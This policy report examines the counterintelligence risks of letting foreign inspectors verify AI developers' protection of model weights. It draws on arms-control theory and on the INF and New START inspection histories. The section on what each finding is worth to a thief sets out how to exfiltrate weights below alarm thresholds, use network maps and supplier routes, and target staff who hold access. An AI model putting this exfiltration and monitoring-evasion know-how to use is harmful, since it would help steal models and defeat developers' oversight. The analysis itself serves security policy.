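# Counterintelligence risks of foreign inspection of AI developers' security

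## What would a foreign security inspector see inside an AI developer?

A foreign security inspection of an AI developer would let one state check that another protects its most powerful AI models from theft. Inspectors from a rival government or an international body would visit the company, examine its defences and judge whether they are as good as its government has promised. The idea arises because states that distrust one another would want proof that the other side is complying with any treaty on advanced AI. By early December 2026, no two rival states had publicly agreed to such an inspection.

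Inspecting an AI developer's security creates a counterintelligence risk because the inspector has to see how the security works to judge it, and the government that reads the report can use it to plan a break-in. Arms-control inspections of missile bases and chemical plants raised a similar problem, and companies face a milder form of it whenever they hire outsiders to test their networks. Most of the evidence comes from arms control and network testing. The rest comes from proposals for AI agreements, which no government has tried.

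### What there is to steal

An AI developer mainly has to guard a very large file. It holds a modern model's weights, the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model's answers become useful. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines, without the developer's monitoring or limits on use.

RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, explained why a thief would target the weights first. Training a leading model takes money, data, chips and know-how; RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy takes far less. The thief needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word),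 and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which the thief might work out from the weights. These prices and models are old, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one is what attracts a thief. A developer also cannot recall a model once it has leaked. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

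This is why an AI treaty might include a duty to guard weights. If two states agree to limit how far they train new models, but one stores a dangerous model carelessly, a third country or a criminal group can steal it and skip the training that the treaty restricts. A state in the lead also has little reason to slow down if its rival can copy its best work. American officials already have this worry about China. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reported that they had found evidence of Chinese-linked entities trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models.

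### What it takes to confirm a high level of security

A promise to guard weights needs some measure of how well. RAND's 2024 study offered one, a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professionals who make a moderate, opportunistic effort.
- Level 3: criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- Level 4: most routine operations by the leading state hacking services.
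- Level 5: most operations to which the most capable of those services give top priority.

An agreement between the United States and China would presumably aim for the top of this scale, because each would expect the other's intelligence services, or services nearly as good, to be among the thieves. The inspecting side would therefore be certifying defences against an attacker very like itself.

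Inspectors might also find little to certify. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and install. If that is still roughly right, early inspections at the highest security level would produce lists of gaps more often than clean results, and those lists would be especially useful to someone trying to steal a model.

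RAND recommended urgent and longer-term security measures to AI developers. The list gives a fair idea of what treaty inspectors would ask for, although RAND did not write it for them.

| Measure that RAND recommended | What an inspector would need to see |
|---|---|
| Keep all copies of the weights on a few controlled, monitored systems | An inventory of copies, and a search for stray ones |
| Reduce the number of people with access | The access list, and the procedure for adding a name |
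| Harden the interfaces through which people use the model | The software and settings that stop a user from extracting the weights |
| Run a programme against insider threats | Screening rules, monitoring of staff, past cases |
| Build several layers of defence | A diagram of the layers, and what happens when one fails |
| Hire outside teams to imitate serious attackers | The teams' reports, and a record of what the developer fixed |
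| Use confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model runs | The make and version of the chips, and who holds the keys |
| Limit physically how fast data can leave | The cables and devices, and the rate they allow |
| Isolate the networks used for training and research | A walk through the building, looking for any connection out |

An inspector could verify little of this from policy documents. A developer may require every copy of the weights to be kept in one place, but if an engineer has left another copy on a test server, only someone who can examine the servers will know. The higher the security level, the more of the working system an inspector has to examine directly.

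### What each finding is worth to a thief

Inspectors at an AI developer would pick up a lot of what arms controllers call collateral information, which is anything inspectors learn beyond the answer to the question they came to settle.

Unpatched weaknesses are the most obvious target. A known flaw in a login system gives an attacker an immediate way in, without the months they might otherwise spend looking for one. The best source would be the reports of hired attack teams, since they describe routes that have already worked. A flaw loses its value once the developer repairs it, so the danger is greatest between the inspector's visit and the repair. However, flaws in the design of a chip or a whole network can take years to repair. One flaw is also rarely enough when a developer has built several layers of defense, because a thief needs a way through each.

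A map of the network would let an intruder go straight to the right machine. Without one, an intruder usually has to explore, which defenders can notice. The exits matter even more than the entrances, because a thief has to get the weights out, and the weights of a leading model run to terabytes. A one-terabyte file would take about three years to send over a connection physically limited to ten kilobytes a second, but under twelve days at one megabyte a second. A thief who learns that the main link is slow but a nearby maintenance link is not knows nearly everything that matters about the exits.

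An inspector would also learn where the weights are stored. RAND's advice to centralise copies is sound, since a company can watch three systems better than three hundred, but it also makes the location of each system more useful to an attacker. An attacker who doesn't know the locations has to search widely, while one with the inspector's notes could concentrate on a single building or cluster of machines, and would know about the backups too.

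A thief who knows a developer's monitoring rules can avoid setting off its alarms. If an alarm goes off when any server sends out more than 100 gigabytes in a day, a thief who knows the limit can take 50 gigabytes a day and steal a two-terabyte model in 40 days without triggering it. A thief who doesn't know the limit has to guess, and guessing too high ends the operation. The developer can change a threshold in an afternoon, but blind spots last longer because they usually exist where someone decided that logging a system was too expensive or slowed researchers down.

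An attacker can bypass a developer's defences by going through its suppliers. The firm that services the developer's cooling equipment or writes its backup software may be much less secure than the developer itself. With confidential computing, the developer also relies on the chip maker's design to keep the weights unreadable while the model runs. A state that knows the exact chip and software version can buy the same product and study it in its own laboratory for as long as it likes, without the developer noticing.

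Names and roles would probably stay useful longest of anything an inspector learned. Many employees of AI companies are already easy to identify from papers and professional profiles, but an outsider lacks the short list of those who can access the weights. RAND advised developers to shorten that list, which reduces the number of people who could betray the company but also narrows a recruiter's search. Inspectors would meet some of these people and could notice who is unhappy, who is careless, and who seems to be doing much of the work of an understaffed team.

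Records of past security incidents are still sensitive because they show which attacks succeeded, how long the defenders took to notice, and what kind of evidence they collected. If the inspecting side carried out one of those attacks, its intelligence service can learn how much of the operation the developer reconstructed. If the inspecting side has an intrusion under way that the records do not mention, the service learns that the intrusion has not been detected.

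An inspector could also learn research ideas that have nothing to do with the developer's defences. RAND left architecture out of its study partly because architecture is so hard to protect, since an engineer can simply memorise it. An inspector could also memorise much of what they might overhear or see on a whiteboard. A visiting inspector is unlikely to leave with the model itself, because nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, but research ideas and the information needed for a later theft are much easier to remember.

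The information an inspector gathers would stay useful to a thief for very different lengths of time. Passwords, alarm thresholds and most software flaws can be changed or fixed, some within hours, and a developer could schedule repairs around a visit. Changing the network design or suppliers would take months or years. Knowledge of a building's layout lasts, as does knowledge of who holds access and what they are like, at least until those people leave. Regular inspections would make expiry less reassuring, because each visit would update the short-lived information and show what the developer had changed since the last one. How much time any of this would save a thief is a matter of judgement, as no rival-state inspection has supplied data. But it seems fairly clear that revealing staff and floor plans is worse than revealing a flaw the developer is about to fix, because the developer has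 no comparable remedy.

### Why counting chips is a different job

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on how much computing power a state has and what it is doing with it, rather than on developers' security. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States. It proposes a coalition, led by Washington and Beijing, that would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and monitor those above 10^22. The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips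 are training new models or only running existing ones.

Those are questions about quantity and use. An inspector can count the chips in a hall correctly without learning whether a thief could get at the models stored there. Security verification means checking that a developer's protections against theft are as good as its government has promised, so the evidence the inspector needs is largely what the developer wants to keep secret.

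The separation is not complete in practice. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, because tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring is not ready, and they list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan. Inspectors who spend months in a data centre will learn where the doors are, when shifts change and who works there, whatever their mandate. The draft also relies on interviews and whistleblowers to police research, which brings inspectors close to employees who would interest an intelligence service. So a treaty about chips alone would still create some of the risk, and one that also obliged states to secure their weights and let inspectors check that they had would create much more.

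### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are a long way from either. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, as the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

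President Donald Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in the spring of 2026 to restart talks on AI. Progress was slow, and a week before their September summit in Washington, the Los Angeles Times reported that senior American officials doubted whether anyone could credibly enforce or verify an AI agreement with China. The two governments held a first round of talks just before the summit (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). According to the White House account reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the summit produced a plan for a channel the two governments could use to tell each other about AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz,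 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

An incident channel involves no inspectors, but it can also expose sensitive information, though on a smaller scale. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that whether the channel lasted would depend on how sensitive information is protected. An alert that an AI system broke into a hospital network is of little use unless it gives some account of how it did so.

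The US and China made further statements about AI in November, but these added little substance. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such tests mainly concern what a model can do, not whether someone can steal it. After Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans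 in charge of military AI*. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when negotiators would write them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Nothing made public by early December gives either country a right to inspect the other's AI developers, for security or any other purpose. Press coverage up to then mentions no formal November session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The two presidents expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

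## Why can inspection reassure a rival and endanger the inspected at once?

Long before AI, states usually refused to let rivals inspect their weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) traced these refusals to what they call the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspection has to show enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the inspecting side gains an advantage in a later conflict.

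Coe and Vaynman thought that fear of secret cheating, the more familiar explanation, did not fully explain why states avoid arms control, because a state can remove that fear by letting its rival inspect it. They wanted to know why states so rarely allow this.

### How the model works

Their model has two states that dispute something of value, such as territory. The inspected side could build new weapons, and the inspecting side wants to know whether it is doing so. Each round runs as follows:

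1. The inspecting side offers a division of whatever is in dispute, or takes a costly action such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. A costly action ends the game.
2. The inspected side decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. If it accepts, it decides whether to pay for secret arming, which may or may not succeed in that round.
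4. At the start of the next round, the inspecting side may detect the arming. Its chances are better if the inspected side has opened up. It never mistakes an honest state for a cheat.

Monitoring can also improve the inspecting side's prospects in a conflict and worsen the inspected side's, because inspectors may recruit sources, find weaknesses or identify targets. Coe and Vaynman show that without this side effect, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected side would allow enough monitoring to make cheating not worthwhile, and the monitoring would not have to be perfect.

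Because of this side effect, a deal that relies on inspectors has to meet two conditions. First, the probability of detecting secret arming, τ, must be high enough to deter cheating. This minimum, τ_min, depends on what the inspected side would lose if caught, compared with what it would gain from new weapons after paying for them. Second, τ must not exceed a maximum, τ_max, because too much access would teach the inspecting side so much that it would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping its word. A deal with inspectors exists only when τ_min ≤ τ_max.

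If satellites and spies already put the chance of detection above the floor, the two states can sign a deal without inspectors, and the ceiling does not matter. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal, and they call a deal with inspectors an open deal.

The model also gives a reason to be cautious about treating a refusal of inspection as a sign of guilt. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, the inspected side keeps inspectors out even though its rival already knows it is arming. Since its arming is not a secret, it refuses only to avoid weakening its position in a conflict.

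### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers and much simpler arithmetic than the model's. Suppose the inspected side would gain 30 points by cheating undetected and lose 20 if caught. At a 50% chance of detection, cheating still brings an average gain of 5 points. At 60%, the expected gain and loss cancel out, so inspection needs at least that chance of detection to remove the incentive to cheat.

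Suppose the inspecting side values the deal at 100 points, and values breaking it and starting an arms race at 70 points if its inspectors have learned nothing. Each ten percentage points added to the chance of catching cheating also gives it military information that makes breaking the deal worth 4 points more. At 60% detection, breaking the deal is worth 94 points, so the inspecting side keeps its word. Breaking it becomes the better choice only above 75%. Any scheme that catches cheating between 60% and 75% of the time would therefore suit both sides.

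If the 4 becomes a 6, perhaps because the weapons under inspection stand in the same hangar as secret ones, breaking the deal is worth 106 points at 60% detection. The ceiling drops to 50%, below the floor, so no inspection scheme can work, even though neither state has become more hostile or more tempted to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman illustrate this by comparing a ban on producing the explosive material for a bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. The plants that produce the material are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without seeing much else. Turning the material into a weapon is a small job that a state could do at any of many military bases and disguise as testing of ordinary explosives. Inspectors would have to search the bases, and would see whatever else was there.

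### Warships, aircraft and missiles

Coe and Vaynman tested the model on negotiations in three settings, chosen because the periods, weapons and states differed widely. For each negotiation, they used cabinet papers, intelligence reports, memoirs and histories to establish whether policymakers at the time thought they could catch cheating without inspectors, given how tempting it was to cheat, and how much they thought inspections would reveal. They did not assign numerical scores to these judgments. They then compared the outcome of each negotiation with the model's prediction.

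Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty considered inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns.

Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor from a distance. A factory could switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly, so a reliable limit would have needed inspectors. Inspection would probably have worked, since both Britain and France believed that Allied supervision of Germany had worked after the First World War. But Britain would not accept inspectors at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared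 exposing "the bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had revealed the shortage, France might have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A poorly defended AI developer would also have a weakness to hide.

The United States and the Soviet Union recognised the problem early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA report warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviets less room to conceal weapons but also reveal more about the United States. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the later SALT I talks succeeded. Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to satellites good enough to replace inspectors.

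The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include inspectors. An early American proposal for inspections at any time and place failed, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. Both governments agreed to narrower inspections after concluding that the risk was small. Soviet political leaders had come to suspect that their military opposed inspection mainly to hide its own incompetence. In the third setting, Iraq before the 2003 war, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors to protect itself from overthrow.

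Arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how much money was at stake, but not how often the tradeoff prevented a deal. Coe and Vaynman also judged the tradeoff's severity partly from records of the same negotiations whose outcomes they wanted to explain, so a failed negotiation could look like one with a severe tradeoff. Internal Soviet documents are scarcer than American ones. The comparisons between an earlier failure and a later success are the best evidence, because much else stayed the same, but even these have rival explanations. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the missile agreements of the 1970s to a change in the missiles themselves. The Soviets had moved military missiles into silos while space rockets still flew from well-known launch sites, so American analysts could tell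 the two apart.

### When civilian industry is in the way

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology decide how hard it is to control. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors will see. They assessed both features in 24 technologies, which they counted as 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

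| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

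Nuclear power shows why both features matter. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need close access. States have accepted such access partly because a visitor to a nuclear plant learns little about the rest of the country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table a "dead zone" because inspectors there would also need close access and would learn a great deal unrelated to the agreement.

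Biotechnology is the one partial exception in the dead zone. States agreed to ban biological weapons in the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty has no inspection system, and negotiations on a protocol to add one collapsed in 2001. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives the example of a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological agents and may stand among valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. An inspector trying to rule out weapons would have to study those processes. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, count this threat to trade secrets among the main reasons no protocol exists.

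The protocol also failed for other reasons. Daley mentions disputes over defensive research and export controls, and Harack and colleagues point out that the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. A government that thinks little is at stake will not give up many secrets to enforce a ban. The protocol's failure is consistent with the theory, but it can't show that the tradeoff alone would have been enough to cause it.

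Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, and predict that efforts to control military AI will meet insurmountable obstacles. They suggest that states might do better to set rules for behaviour, whose effects others can observe, than to limit capabilities. Their prediction applies only in part to a treaty on guarding model weights. Such a treaty avoids much of the problem of telling military from civilian use, because the same security measures can protect a model that writes advertisements and one that plans air strikes, and an inspector of security does not need to know what a model is for. Integration remains a problem, since the same cluster of computers may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, as Daley notes. An inspector checking the cluster's security could learn about all of them.

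### Better sensors and demands for more access

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, explains why better instruments can make agreement harder, even if they seem an obvious replacement for human inspectors who see too much. Satellites are the easy case because a state uses them to photograph its rival with or without a treaty, so checking compliance with the pictures exposes the rival to no additional spying.

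An instrument inside a facility is riskier. The host needs to control what it records and to know what it has recorded, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The host has little such control over human inspectors. It can choose their route and confiscate their notes, but cannot stop them from turning their heads or find out what they remember. A fixed camera is better because the host can limit its view and resolution. A secret or unfamiliar sensor may be very bad, because the host has to assume that it collects more than the treaty allows. The inspecting side could explain how the sensor works, but this might reveal its own technology. Vaynman judged that using AI in monitoring would on balance make agreements less likely, partly because neither side could be sure what an algorithm would do with the information it received.

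That uncertainty grows as records accumulate. Daley considers a scheme in which AI developers regularly send summaries of how they use their chips. One summary might reveal almost nothing, but a long series could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine the series with data on electricity use, satellite images, hiring and publications to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also store the records and analyse them again years later with better software.

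Security reports would have the same problem. Suppose inspectors publish only a yearly pass or fail for each of ten defences. Five years of results might show that one defence fails after every major upgrade, so a thief would know when to try.

Daley combines these difficulties into a feedback loop. His test case is an imagined agreement between the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Each government fears spying, so it restricts what the monitors can see. The restrictions leave doubt about compliance, which opponents of the agreement use to demand stronger proof. Stronger proof requires more access, which renews the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can detect more cheating, but it also makes each disclosure more dangerous, so it can speed up the loop.

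Daley cites the nuclear test ban talks of 1963 as a precedent. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed such inspections.

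No AI agreement has yet gone through Daley's loop, so it remains an argument about what would probably happen. The opposite happened in the talks on intermediate-range missiles, where American officials reduced their demands once they considered what Soviet inspectors would see in return. Reciprocity can therefore limit demands for access, but it works less well on people who don't have to grant access themselves, such as legislators who oppose the agreement anyway.

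Daley wants to slow the loop by requiring what he calls filterability. A monitoring system is filterable if technical and institutional safeguards can separate the answer about compliance from the collateral information, and if the inspected side can check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A sealed device that displays only "yes" or "no" meets the first condition but fails the second if the host cannot tell whether it is also recording the room. Daley says it is conjecture whether monitoring of AI computing could meet both conditions against a hostile state, and that no such safeguard can limit what a rival infers from its other sources.

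### When the defences are what inspectors check

Filtering what inspectors see is easiest when the secret is separate from what they verify. Inspectors counting missiles don't need to know how the missiles work or where the nearby radar is weak, so a cover or a restricted route can hide those details. But when inspectors verify an AI developer's security, the details they check are the same ones the developer needs to keep secret.

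This overlap also occurs outside AI. Vaynman describes cases in which the same fact both proves compliance and creates a vulnerability, and she considers the tradeoff in such cases impossible to remove. Her example is a treaty that requires a state to reveal the locations of its bases, which also gives its rival a list of targets. That disclosure is much less dangerous now that rivals can usually find the bases by satellite, but satellites cannot reveal the rules that trigger a developer's alarms.

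Theft also weakens a restraint in Coe and Vaynman's model, where the inspecting side exploits what it has learned by attacking or arming, and so gives up the deal. In the invented example, the inspecting side had to choose between 100 points from the deal and 94 from breaking it. If it could copy an AI model without being noticed, it would keep the 100 points and have the AI model as well. Its restraint would then depend largely on the risk of getting caught, which falls as its inspectors learn more about the alarms.

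On the other hand, the inspecting side may not need as much proof as it would in an arms treaty, because the temptation to cheat should usually be weaker. A state that neglects the security it promised saves some money and perhaps speeds up its research, but it also leaves its own best models exposed to thieves, whereas a state that cheats on a missile limit gets more missiles. Honest mistakes are a bigger worry, because a government may sincerely believe that its developers are secure and be wrong, and the threat of punishment does little to prevent that.

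Inspectors can also check some security claims by testing how well a defence performs, without learning how it works. If a treaty limits the data leaving a building to ten kilobytes a second, an inspector can send a test file and time it without studying the device that enforces the limit. A team of testers could try to remove a dummy file and report only whether they succeeded.

Results are weaker evidence of security against the most capable attackers. A failed break-in attempt shows only that one team could not get in during the time it had, while a leading state hacking service might spend years on the same target. An absence of known thefts shows even less, because a good thief leaves few traces. Harack and colleagues explain that it is usually much easier to prove that something exists than that it does not, and the claim that the weights have no unguarded way out is the harder kind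 to prove. A rival also learns from a bad result that a weakness exists, even if the report leaves out the details.

Some of the work would resemble counting missiles, especially where a treaty sets a limit that inspectors can measure. Other questions would still require looking inside a developer's security. To judge whether a developer would notice an employee copying the model weights a little at a time, inspectors would have to examine what it monitors and what it ignores.

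### Why workable tradeoffs may still exist

Harack and colleagues accept that the tradeoff can be severe, but they think workable versions are likely for most of the AI agreements they examined. They say its severity depends on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors learn beyond the answer they need, and how much the rival can find out on its own. There might be no tradeoff at all if a method revealed only compliance, or if the rival's intelligence services had already discovered everything else an inspection might reveal.

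Harack and colleagues also have practical reasons for optimism. Building and running advanced AI takes specialised chips, which are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Computers around the world already use cryptography to verify digital claims for one another. Harack and colleagues think purpose-built hardware could use similar methods to check what happens in data centres while protecting the work, although developing this would take a few years of serious effort. They also assumed from the start that armies and intelligence agencies would use the same chips for secret work. A scheme that satisfied those agencies should satisfy most companies.

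The argument is strongest for rules about computation, because whether a training run stayed below an agreed size is a narrow question that a machine might be able to answer without showing anyone the model. Security also depends on people, buildings and habits, which are harder to reduce to a yes or no. Some disclosures could still be harmless if the rival already has the information. For example, a rival that has identified a developer's senior engineers from their publications gains little from being told their names. But the inspected side will rarely know how much its rival has found out, so it will tend to treat most disclosures as harmful. The wording of the treaty can help more reliably, because checking a promise to keep outgoing data below a fixed rate takes much less access than checking a promise of "adequate protection".

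## How did American and Russian inspectors check weapons without learning too much?

After the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests failed, Moscow and Washington took almost 25 years to find a form of inspection that both could accept. In the talks, Moscow had offered three visits a year and Washington had wanted seven. The difference mattered because Soviet leaders regarded inspection as a cover for espionage, and each visit would bring another team of foreigners with instruments near secret sites. Daley points out that the two governments had not agreed how an inspection would work either. That probably mattered as much as the number of visits, because three inspections with unlimited access could reveal more than seven with restricted access.

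Later treaties dealt with this by setting out in great detail where inspectors could stand, what they could carry and what they could measure.

### Watching the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of roughly 300 to 3,400 miles. Three months before the signing, President Ronald Reagan's advisers met with him to discuss the unsettled issues, and verification was at the top of their list, according to Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*.

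One of the hardest problems was monitoring a missile factory at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. Both missiles left by rail in sealed canisters of similar size and weight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from the American inspection agency's official history, the main difference was in their stages. The SS-20 had two and the SS-25 had three, and the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. American inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

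The treaty let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits day and night and patrol the fence, but could not enter the plant. Eight times a year, the Americans at Votkinsk could choose a missile canister to be opened. This limited how much they saw, but the Soviets could not predict which canisters they would choose, so hiding an SS-20 in any of them was risky.

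Soviet inspectors got similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They could inspect vehicles carrying missile stages, or cargo longer than 3.68 metres and more than 1.02 metres in diameter, but they had no right to search smaller cargo, even if it was secret. American escorts watched them work and checked their measurements, according to the same history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

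The Soviets tightly restricted the American inspectors' movements at Votkinsk. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the American team in 1991, described 30 people living on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a day in advance to leave, the Soviets often refused, and an escort came with them whenever they went out. These restrictions made it difficult for an inspector to recruit a source or look around the city.

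The treaty also gave each government some control over which inspectors came. Greco (1991) explained in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that a host could remove any name from the list of resident inspectors by objecting within 20 days, but needed a specific reason to remove someone who came only for short inspections. The stricter rule for residents makes sense, because someone who lives beside a factory for months has more time to get to know its workers.

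The treaty's secrecy rule was less useful to the host. Inspectors could not disclose what they had learned without permission, but Greco's account shows that this permission came from their own government. The rule could therefore keep a finding out of the newspapers but could not keep it from the inspectors' own intelligence service.

### The dispute over an X-ray machine

The Americans planned to measure the second stages at Votkinsk with CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar to pass through. Soviet negotiators had proposed using imaging devices to measure missiles in their canisters. The two governments signed a memorandum on the machine's requirements and installation in December 1989, and American experts declared the scanner ready early the next year.

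Soviet officials disagreed, raising concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that they wanted to stop the machine from photographing more of the missile than was needed to measure it. An X-ray that shows where a rocket stage ends can also reveal something about how the stage is built. Storing the images on tape increases this risk because experts at home can study them for as long as they like.

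On 1 March 1990, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviets refused, so both sides agreed to park it in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed what to do. It stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when Soviet officials said they were taking it away. They opened the canister for the Americans to look inside, but moved that missile and two others out without a scan. James Baker, the US Secretary of State, protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze.

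The governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, who spent five days reviewing the machine's technical details and procedures. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan take its intended measurements. By the end of March, the Americans were scanning railcars. Lifflander (2015), writing in The Moscow Times, called the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty and described it as a disagreement about whether the machine was ready. That is compatible with the Soviet worry about secrets, because the host would not consider a machine ready if it recorded too much.

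The experts could settle the dispute quickly because everybody knew the inspectors needed only the length and diameter of one rocket stage. Anything else in the image was collateral information, and the two sides could look for ways to leave it out. Still, the machine had led to a protest between foreign ministers, even though it was needed for only two measurements.

### One New START inspection, step by step

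Washington and Moscow next negotiated over long-range nuclear weapons, which mattered more to both. In February 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz told colleagues they would have to balance the intrusiveness of the inspections they demanded against the effect on America's security. The first treaty, START, followed in 1991. New START replaced it and came into force on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The new treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads.

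Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One, at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight were Type Two, at places that held only non-deployed weapons or at former weapons sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explained that there could be fewer inspections than under the first START treaty because each visit covered more and the Americans already had basic data on Russian sites from inspections between 1994 and 2009. The two countries carried out 328 New START inspections in all.

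A Type One inspection of a Russian missile base shows how the rules worked. Most of the details below come from the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*.

**Choosing the inspectors.** Each government proposed inspectors in advance, and the other could object to a name. Russia could also require the recall of an inspector it had already accepted if it found that the person was under indictment in Russia, had been convicted there, had been expelled, or had broken the inspection rules. Working for an intelligence service was not grounds for recall. At least two members of each team had to speak the host's language, which helped the inspection but also let them understand conversations around them.

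The United States gave Russia at least 32 hours' notice before a team of up to ten inspectors landed at an agreed airport. The team then had four hours to name the base it wanted to see, and Russia had 24 hours to take the team there. Russian escorts decided how the inspectors moved around the country.

The annex lists what a team could bring, down to two pocket calculators, ten flashlights and 100 tamper-proof seals. Russia could examine everything and impound any item it thought could do something unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors could not use their own phones or other personal electronics at the base.

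Some equipment came from the host instead, so the Americans had to trust a Russian device. The inspectors used Russian satellite navigation receivers to confirm that they were at the right silo. They first tested two receivers at known locations near the airport, with each side choosing one location. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the escorts kept until the team reached the silo. The Americans could see whether anyone had tampered with the receivers, and Russia did not have to let an American device into the base.

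At the base, the Russians gave the inspectors figures for the missiles there, including how many warheads each one carried. The inspectors chose one missile to check. The Russians prepared the front of it out of sight and could put a separate cover over each reentry vehicle, the cone that carries a warhead. The covers hid the details of the cones, but the inspectors could count them and compare the total with the Russians' figure.

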